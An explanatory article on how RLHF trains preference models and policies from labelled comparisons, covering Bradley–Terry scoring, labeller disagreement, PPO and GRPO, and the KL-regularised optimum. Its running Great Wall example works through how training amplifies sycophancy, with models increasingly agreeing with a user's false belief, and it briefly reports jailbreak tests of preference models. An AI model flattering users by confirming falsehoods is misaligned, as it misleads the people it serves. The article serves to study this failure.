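# Preference models and behaviour models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how each learns from labelled comparisons

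## Two models trained from one set of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use a large collection of these choices to train two models in turn. The preference model learns to predict which of two answers people would choose, which it does by giving each answer a score. The behaviour model, which users talk to, then learns to write answers that score highly. Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots, and by 2022 companies were using it to turn general text predictors into assistants. Most papers call the preference model a "reward model" and the behaviour model a "policy".

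### Language models and demonstrations

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer y, written π(y | x). Training changes how likely each answer is.

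Take, as a running example, a user who writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks why. The belief is false, since the Wall is far too narrow to see from that distance. A real model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible replies. Suppose there are only three:

| Answer | What it does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees warmly and explains why the Wall is visible | 0.3 |
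| B | Corrects the belief politely | 0.4 |
| C | Corrects the belief curtly | 0.3 |

These are the probabilities under the reference model, which is the behaviour model before any training on preferences. It corrects the user 70% of the time.

A model gets its initial probabilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. They usually begin with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers that people wrote as good examples. This training makes similar answers more probable.

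Training on demonstrations alone has known weaknesses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that it does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. A demonstration carries no information about the answers that nobody wrote. If someone writes B for the Great Wall prompt, training raises the probability of B at the expense of both A and C, although A is false and C is merely rude.

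### What a comparison records

A labelled comparison consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking which answer a person chose. Unlike a demonstration, it shows a worse answer next to a better one, but it doesn't record why the person preferred one answer or by how much.

The label records which answer someone preferred, but not why. Someone who picks B over C is presumably responding to the tone, because both answers correct the mistake. Someone who picks A over C may like the warmth, may share the false belief, or may not have checked the facts. The missing reason matters in practice because labellers often do not check. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, told their workers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers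 containing web links that did not work.

The usual label also doesn't record how strongly a worker preferred one answer to the other. Bai and colleagues' interface let workers express this, but the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. A narrow choice of B over C would therefore count as much as an emphatic choice of B over A.

The labels also don't record absolute quality. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown. Even if both answers are wrong, one is still labelled as chosen.

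Whether "chosen" marks the better or the worse answer depends on the instructions given to workers. To collect data on harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked workers to provoke the model and then choose the more harmful of two answers, so "chosen" marked the worse answer in that data.

Models generate the answers that people compare, so labellers never see any answer the models never give. Two independent draws from the reference model in the example produce one A and one B 24% of the time, one B and one C 24% of the time, and one A and one C 18% of the time. In the remaining 34% of draws, the two answers are identical and there is nothing to compare.

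### Why developers collect comparisons

Judging is easier than writing, which Lambert calls one of the core intuitions behind preference data. The idea goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), the paper that set the pattern for the field. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a body very different from a human's.

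Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, although scoring out of ten would also spare them from writing responses themselves. They also tested how well a model could learn from each kind of signal when a program supplied perfect labels. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. The robot result may matter little for chat, where the main reason to use comparisons is that people can make them more reliably than they can give scores.

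Labellers' comparisons are only relatively reliable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that their trained labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that the company's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Two people picking at random would agree half the time.

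### The pipeline

The system that Ouyang and colleagues built at OpenAI, called InstructGPT, shows the stages in their standard order.

1. About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them. This dataset covered some 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the team sampled several answers from its models, between four and nine for each prompt.
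3. Contractors ranked the answers. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so one sitting produced many labelled comparisons.
4. The team trained the preference model on those comparisons, adjusting it so that chosen answers tended to score above rejected ones. It started from a fine-tuned model whose last layer, the one that produces token probabilities, they had replaced with an output of a single number.
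5. The behaviour model, starting from the fine-tuned model of the first stage, wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts. The preference model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

The two models that come out of this differ in almost every respect:

| | Preference model | Behaviour model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A prompt and a finished answer | A prompt |
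| Output | One number, the score r(x, y) | A probability distribution over answers |
| Training data | Labelled comparisons | Demonstrations, then prompts with its own answers and their scores |
| Human labels in its training | Yes | None |
| Deployed to users | Normally not | Yes |

The row on human labels is easy to miss. Ouyang and colleagues describe the dataset for the last stage as "without any human labels". If a labeller chooses B over A for the Great Wall prompt, that choice changes the preference model and goes no further. The behaviour model's training uses only the numbers that the preference model gives to A and to B, whether or not those numbers reflect what the labeller had in mind. Developers often repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the latest behaviour model's answers, but the new labels take the same route. (A different method, direct preference optimization,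 does away with the separate preference model and trains the behaviour model on the comparisons themselves.)

Reinforcement learning uses a separate preference model because it needs a great deal of human judgement, which is slow to collect. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 human comparisons. According to *learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the project, their behaviour model trained for a million episodes, each with one summary and one score. Contractors could not have scored summaries at that rate. In the same account, OpenAI calls the preference model "only a proxy" for human preferences, because it learns from a small amount of data about a narrow range of summaries.

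For this reason developers usually keep the behaviour model from moving too far from the reference model, whose answers resemble those the preference model learned to judge. They measure the movement with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The sum runs over all answers y. A behaviour model that still gave the three Great Wall answers with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would have a divergence of 0. One that always gave A would have a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.20. One that always gave B would have a divergence of ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, which is lower because the reference model was more likely to give B than A. During training, developers multiply the divergence by a weight, β, and subtract the result from the score. Lambert explains in *Training Overview*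 that the larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less the scores can change it.

### History, 2017 to 2022

The modern arrangement of two networks, one predicting human choices and one acting on the predictions, dates from 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. The two networks trained side by side, with fresh labels arriving throughout. When the researchers instead collected all the labels at the start, the system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

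Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language in 2020, training models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on demonstrations. This was strong evidence for the method, though only on one fairly well-defined task.

InstructGPT extended the method in 2022 to whatever customers typed. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a post by OpenAI, announced that such models had become the default for OpenAI's paying developers and described this as the first use of the company's alignment research in a product. The post also acknowledged that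 the models had learned the preferences of the labellers and of the researchers who instructed those labellers, with some influence from customers.

A few months later, Bai and colleagues described Anthropic's assistant. Their term "preference model" best describes what the first of the two models does. They skipped the fine-tuning on human demonstrations, and later in the project they updated both models with new comparisons roughly every week. By the end they had about 162,000 comparisons, about 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmful behaviour.

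### Training signals in 2026

Human comparisons now supply only part of the training signal. When a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code that has to pass tests, developers can reward the model for passing without using a preference model. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training. JetBrains fine-tuned its coding model and then trained it with checkable rewards (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Learned preference models are now used mainly for open-ended conversation, where no program can determine which answer is better. NVIDIA made checkable tasks the main stage for one of its models and used RLHF in a separate, later stage to improve the quality of interaction (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). *GLM-5* (2026)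 describes scoring general conversation with a mixture of fixed rules and learned models. Some preference models have also changed form. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), whose training data include human comparisons, reads two answers side by side and writes out their strengths and weaknesses before scoring them. Others help to build the fine-tuning data. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a preference model picks the best of several machine-written chat answers to use as a demonstration. Labels also increasingly come from AI. Human labels are expensive (a fairly small contract costs about $500,000), and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI-written labels or ready-made preference models instead. It is not publicly known how much of the newest models' preference data comes from people and how much from AI.

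## What the preference model learns from comparisons

Labellers choose between answers, but a preference model produces scores. Learning scores from choices requires an assumption about how choices depend on scores, usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s, and Elo chess ratings use a version of it.

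### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a positive strength p. The chance that someone chooses answer i over answer j is then i's share of their combined strength:

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An answer three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so developers write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) gives

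P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Suppose that the preference model gives the three Great Wall answers scores of 1 for A (warm and false), 0.5 for B (polite and true) and −0.5 for C (curt and true). These scores imply the following choices:

| Comparison | Score gap | Predicted share choosing the first answer |
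|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 62% |
| B over C | 1.0 | 73% |
| A over C | 1.5 | 82% |

A has the highest score because labellers chose it most often; the formula does not take into account that A is false. The last row follows from the other two because the gaps between scores must add up. If labellers had chosen A over C only 60% of the time, no three scores could have reproduced all three percentages.

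Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. The preference model gives each label a probability of σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and training looks for the scores that make the whole set of labels as probable as possible. That means maximising a product of many probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so each comparison contributes a loss of

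−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

With the scores above, a comparison adds 0.47 to the loss if the labeller chooses A over B, and 0.97 if they choose B over A.

### How much each comparison teaches

Training adjusts the network in small steps, and the size of each step depends on the slope of the loss, or gradient. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the slope of −log σ is −(1 − σ). Each comparison therefore pushes the gap in favour of the chosen answer with a strength of 1 − σ, which is one minus the probability the model gave the label. The strength is 0.05 if that probability was 95%, 0.5 if it was 50%, and 0.95 if it was 5%.

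*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "implicit hard-example mining", because training concentrates on difficult pairs without anyone selecting them. Under the formula, the force is larger for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round than for pairs with similar scores, although the guide describes it as largest for the latter. This means that a labeller's mistake on an easy pair moves the scores as strongly as a surprising preference, since the two look the same in the data.

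The same formula explains where the scores settle. Suppose 62 of every 100 labellers choose A over B. Each of their labels increases the gap between the scores by 1 − σ, and each of the other 38 reduces it by σ. These changes cancel out when σ equals 0.62, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.5. If all 100 chose A, no label would reduce the gap, and it would keep growing as long as training continued. This is one reason to stop early. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that developers usually go through the comparisons only once to avoid overfitting, in which the model fits quirks of the training labels and predicts new ones less well. Ouyang and colleagues ran into overfitting even within a single pass, because each answer in a ranking appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

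How much a preference model learns also depends on which comparisons developers pay for. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the expected information from a comparison is proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the probability that a labeller prefers the first response. Other things being equal, a pair that splits labellers evenly is expected to provide about 25 times as much information as one on which 99% agree.

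### A language model with one output

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, at each token of text. The list has 4,096 numbers in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 12,288 in GPT-3. A preference model replaces the next-token output layer with one that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce the score. Developers usually use the hidden state at the final token, by which point the network has processed the whole answer.

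Liu and colleagues point out that if the rest of the network stayed fixed, training would amount to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' hidden states. Anything that adds the same amount to both answers' scores cancels out. In practice, training adjusts the whole network, so the hidden states change too.

The preference model can be much smaller than the behaviour model that learns from it. Ouyang and colleagues used preference models with 6 billion parameters, even to train a behaviour model with 175 billion. This saved computing power, and they had found that training a preference model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

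This design also affects how much the model learns from a comparison. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) splits the gradient into two factors, the prediction error described above and the distance between the two answers' hidden states. When the hidden states are close together, the updates from the chosen and the rejected answer nearly cancel. For example, two explanations that differ only in whether the Great Wall "can" or "cannot" be seen from the Moon may have very similar hidden states, so a label on that pair would change the model little, even though that one word determines which explanation is true.

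### Ratings and written judgements

Instead of comparisons, developers can collect ratings, for instance from 0 to 4, and train the model to predict them. For years it was unclear which method worked better, because no public dataset had both kinds of label, each collected for its purpose, on the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) provided both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. For each task, three to five annotators rated two answers separately, then said which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better), and explained why. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained. The researchers trained several preference models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each pair a better answer with a worse one.

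| What the model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, with the standard loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with stronger preferences weighted more heavily | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Comparisons, reading both answers and naming the better one | 90.0 |
| The same, but writing out a justification first | 88.1 |

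Ratings and weighted comparisons performed almost equally well. Using the strength of each preference made a bigger difference than the choice between the two formats, which counts against the common practice of reducing every label to "chosen" and "rejected". Combining the formats improved results further, and a final extrapolation step raised the score to 94.1. Each kind of label seems to contain information that the other lacks. When two answers had received the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) offers a theoretical reason why ratings also help with comparisons. The more accurately a model predicts ratings, the lower the upper limit on its errors in ordering pairs.

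The models that wrote justifications did worst. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models' task is harder, since they must judge both answers and then compare the judgements. They also caution that they had only about 6,600 training tasks, with free-form justifications. NVIDIA, where most of the team worked, still chose a preference model of this kind for Nemotron-Cascade 2. An ordinary preference model produces a score with about one token's worth of computation, whereas a written judgement can take hundreds of tokens. This difference matters because reinforcement learning may need a million scores.

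### What the labels leave open

Adding 100 to all three Great Wall scores would leave every predicted choice unchanged. Labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. Scores are therefore not comparable across prompts. If A scores 1 and a poem written for a different prompt scores 3, the poem isn't necessarily the better answer. Training does give each prompt's scores an overall level, because all prompts share the network's weights, but the labels provide no information for correcting that level.

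Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by the same constant, rather than a different one for each prompt, so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. On RewardBench, the best model from Wang and colleagues gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and an individual score couldn't be interpreted on its own. Their ratings model didn't have this problem, because a 4 meant "perfectly helpful" for every prompt. Developers can use such a model to discard every answer below a fixed standard, but they can use a Bradley–Terry model only to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt.

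The size of a gap measures how predictable the labellers' choice is, not how much better the chosen answer is. If 95% of labellers prefer a neatly formatted answer to an untidy one with the same content, the gap is 2.9. If one of two medical answers contains a dangerous dose, but only 60% of labellers choose the safe one because the rest don't notice, the gap is 0.4. The preference model has correctly learned to predict what people choose in both cases, but the gap is much smaller for the medical answers, where the difference matters far more.

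Careless labelling shrinks the gaps between learned scores, just as indifference does. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each labeller has a consistency factor that multiplies the score difference. In these models, halving a labeller's consistency has the same effect on their choices as halving the strength of their views.

The scores do have a precise meaning if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved that, under this assumption and with ideal training, e^r is proportional to what they call the labeller's implicit preference distribution. For the Great Wall answers, scores of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 correspond to 55% for A, 33% for B and 12% for C, the chances that a labeller shown all three would pick each one. When they simulated such a labeller, a model trained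 on 32,768 comparisons closely recovered the distribution.

Real people fit the assumption less well. Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people's preferences drift over time, depend on how the question is framed, and can be circular when the choices are complex. The score also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, so it doesn't show which quality was responsible for it.

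### How well preference models predict people

The standard test is ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher score. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) divided their labellers into five groups and trained preference models on four groups at a time, testing each model on the group left out. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. Both figures are close to the labellers' 72.6% agreement with one another, so the model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice did.

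Agreement is no higher in more recent work with experts. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. A model trained on these preferences to write grading criteria for each question was 65.7% accurate.

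Some of the disagreement comes from people contradicting their own earlier judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people judged 75 pairs for a second time after three days. They chose the same answer in 68.0% of cases overall, in 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but it suggests that many weak preferences are close to random, which supports Anthropic's decision to discard the weakest ones.

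Accuracy also varies a great deal between preference models and between subjects. *DualEval* (2026) compared a proprietary model with a public one on prompts from an arena, a service where people vote between two models' answers. The test left out ties:

| Prompts | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
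| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

The public model's accuracy on coding was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A team that adopts a ready-made preference model could be training on a very weak signal.

A preference model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two answers. Two people picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always picks the more popular answer matches a random person 80% of the time. Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling for the model, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* does, but a model that reaches this level may still have room to improve, and its remaining errors need not all come from ambiguous pairs.

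### When labellers disagree

So far, the example has treated labellers as one population with some random variation. Suppose instead that half of them choose A over B 90% of the time, and the other half choose B over A 90% of the time. The combined labels split evenly, so the preference model gives A and B equal scores, as it would if every labeller were indifferent.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not part of the preference model's input, such as who the labeller was. It proves that a Bradley–Terry model trained on such labels ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the alternatives. The proof covers an ideal case, with unlimited data and a model that can give any answer any score.

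Suppose a new set of labellers compares the Great Wall answers. Sixty per cent like to hear that they are right and rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40 per cent know the facts and rank them B, C, A. Each labeller always chooses according to their ranking. The pairs come from the reference model, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The best-fitting scores are then about 0.41 for A, 0.64 for B and −1.04 for C.

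| Comparison | Labels | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 44% |
| A over C | 60% | 81% |
| B over C | 100% | 84% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest score because it wins every comparison with C. The model therefore wrongly predicts that B beats A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count is known for this flaw, as it can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head.

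In this case the failing favours the true answer, but that depends on how often C appears. If C made up less than a fifth of the answers drawn, A would score highest, although no labeller had changed their mind. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which raising one answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The effect persists even with an infinite number of labels. Labellers can also gain by lying under the Borda count. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, A would score highest.

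The ranking can also work against a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. For the others, knowing about the grants may determine whether they can afford to go. Each label counts the same however much the labeller cares, so the preference model learns to give low scores to responses that mention the grants.

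The researchers also tested a case of hidden context in real data. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons followed different instructions, and a model trained on both sets isn't given the instructions that applied to each comparison. They tested preference models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of the jailbreaks. A model trained only on the harmlessness data did so for 3.7%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. A model trained on both did so for 25.1%.

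Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that the labels conflict. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the range, one version of the method put the harmful answer first for only 13.4% of the jailbreaks, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also starts from a broader probabilistic model and derives Bradley–Terry as a special case under particular assumptions.

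Shirali and colleagues argue that the average of people's individual scores is the natural target for a single model that serves different types of user. The Bradley–Terry score instead reflects how often an answer wins, so it loses most of the information about how strongly each person feels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the rankings by Borda count and by average score match if disagreement behaves like random noise that is the same for every answer. When people differ systematically, the rankings can diverge. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups of readers: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one mildly prefers medium length. Long and short summaries have the highest average score, but medium ones win the Borda count. They win only about 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, but a ranking ignores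 the size of the margin. Shirali and colleagues also proved that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons. Developers would have to record something about who gave each label. Even knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person would allow a better approximation.

The true average may not always be preferable. Counting strong feelings in full would help the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the group with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI acknowledged that matching the average labeller may be the wrong aim, and suggested giving more weight to a minority group's preferences when a text affects that group disproportionately. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and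 colleagues (2024) object to averaging altogether because it produces inaccurate scores for subgroups, and propose adapting the scores to each user. That suits questions of taste, such as the length of a summary, but works badly for the Great Wall question, because the preference model would score the false answer even higher for the users who most want to hear that they are right.

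## What the behaviour model learns from the preference model's scores

Once the preference model is finished, the behaviour model learns from the scores of answers it writes itself.

### One training step

A single step on the Great Wall prompt could go like this:

1. The behaviour model writes four answers, which happen to be A, B, B and C.
2. The preference model gives them scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5.
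3. The training software subtracts the average, 0.375, from each score. The result, called the advantage, is 0.625 for A, 0.125 for each B and −0.875 for C.
4. The software adjusts the behaviour model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage means a larger adjustment.

The next step uses other prompts and fresh answers. Lambert writes that a run can include thousands or even millions of such batches. The setting is simpler than most reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that the whole answer counts as one action and does not affect which prompt comes next. In a video game, by contrast, every move changes the situation the player faces next.

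The rule in the fourth step is called the policy gradient. Its simplest form, REINFORCE, changes the weights by an amount proportional to

(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of answer y fastest. The first factor determines how far the weights move along that direction, and whether they move forwards or backwards. Averaged over many samples, these changes follow the direction that increases the expected score fastest.

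The number b is the baseline, which in the example is the average score. Without it, if a preference model gave every answer 100 extra points, each update would strongly raise the probability of whichever answers were sampled, including C. These increases would balance out over many samples, because raising one answer's probability lowers the others', but any single step would mostly reflect which answers were sampled. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the answer. The prompt's expected score is the baseline that most reduces noise in the updates.

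The average update is easy to work out for a model that stores one adjustable number per answer and turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. Each number then changes by the answer's probability times its advantage. Under the reference model the expected score is 0.35, and one fairly large step has this effect:

| Answer | Starting probability | Advantage | Change (probability × advantage) | New probability |
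|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (warm, false) | 0.300 | +0.65 | +0.195 | 0.357 |
| B (polite, true) | 0.400 | +0.15 | +0.060 | 0.416 |
| C (curt, true) | 0.300 | −0.85 | −0.255 | 0.228 |

B, the polite correction, becomes more likely at first because its score of 0.5 is above average. As A becomes more common and C disappears, the average rises above 0.5, and training then makes B less likely, even though the preference model still gives it the same score.

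This detour can be long. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulated a case in which the best answer scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more common at the start, the model first moved nearly all its probability to the mediocre answer and then stalled. The rarer the best answer was, the longer the delay. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer −1 removed the delay in this case.

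### What PPO and GRPO add

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, adds a value model and clipping to the basic rule. The value model is another network that estimates the final score from a partly written answer, which provides a baseline for every token. Clipping limits how far one batch of answers can move the behaviour model. PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. If the limit is 20%, a token in an above-average answer stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%.

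With these devices, PPO can require four models in memory at once: the behaviour model, the reference model, the preference model and the value model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) questioned whether language models need them. In their runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the model and dataset. They argue that researchers designed PPO for tasks where learning starts from scratch and a single bad update can do great damage. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each point, so its updates are much steadier.

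Their preferred method compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. In the step above, the other three scores average 0.17, so A has an advantage of 0.83.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also does without a value model. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the four advantages become 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 answers to each question. *DeepSeekMath* notes that comparing answers within a group suits preference models because they learned from comparisons between answers to the same question. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping, though *OR Else* (2026) points out that the method of calculating advantages can be chosen separately from the method of limiting updates.

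Dividing by the standard deviation can make a near tie count as much as a clear win. If a group contains just two answers, their advantages are 1 and −1 whether their scores differ by 2 points or by 0.002. The original formula also averages over the tokens in each answer, so the longer a bad answer is, the less each token is penalised. *OR Else* mentions a later variant, Dr. GRPO, that corrects a bias towards longer answers.

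### The objective and its optimum

Pursuing the score alone damages the model's writing. Ahmadian and colleagues note that without a KL penalty its text becomes less coherent. The standard objective therefore combines the expected score with the penalty:

maximise Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Writing out the KL divergence shows that this is the average, over the behaviour model's answers, of a penalised score:

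r(x, y) − β · ln [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

An answer's penalised score falls as the answer becomes more common than it was under the reference model, and rises as it becomes rarer.

The best possible behaviour model follows from a short argument. Move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another. The objective changes by that amount times the difference between their penalised scores. If the scores differ, moving probability towards the higher one improves the objective, so at the optimum every answer must have the same penalised score, c. Solving for π gives π_ref · exp((r − c)/β), and c must take the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is

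π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref · exp(r/β) over all answers.

With β = 0.5, the exponential factors for A, B and C are e², e¹ and e⁻¹, or about 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 2.22, 1.09 and 0.11, which add up to 3.41. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03. All three answers then have a penalised score of 0.61. A model that always gave A would get a score of 1 but a penalty of 0.60, so the objective would be only 0.40.

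| | A | B | C | Share of answers correcting the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 70% |
| β = 1 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 51% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 35% |
| β = 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.002 | 15% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 1% |

At β = 0.5, the behaviour model agrees with the false belief more than twice as often as before, even though only 62% of labellers chose A over B. This happens because training doesn't reproduce the labellers' split. The labellers' odds of choosing A over B were about 1.65 to 1, and the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by 1.65 raised to the power 1/β, which is 1.65 if β is 1, 2.7 if β is 0.5 and almost 150 if β is 0.1. The 65% is the correct solution to the problem the developers set, so no part of the optimisation has malfunctioned. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia,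 2026) gives a general condition for when training makes a trait more common.

The formula describes an ideal that, as Shapira and colleagues note, algorithms such as PPO approximate when they run close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Many runs end well before convergence. The formula also gives only how often the trained model produces each answer, not whether the model represents the labellers' preferences internally.

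### Best-of-N

Developers can also use the scores without changing the behaviour model. In best-of-N sampling, the behaviour model writes N answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

With N = 4, the user gets A whenever at least one of the four draws is A. The chance that none of them is A is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so the user gets A about 76% of the time. The user gets B when there is no A but at least one B, about 23% of the time, and C only when all four draws are C, 0.8% of the time. Agreement with the false belief is therefore more common with four draws than after training to the optimum at β = 0.5.

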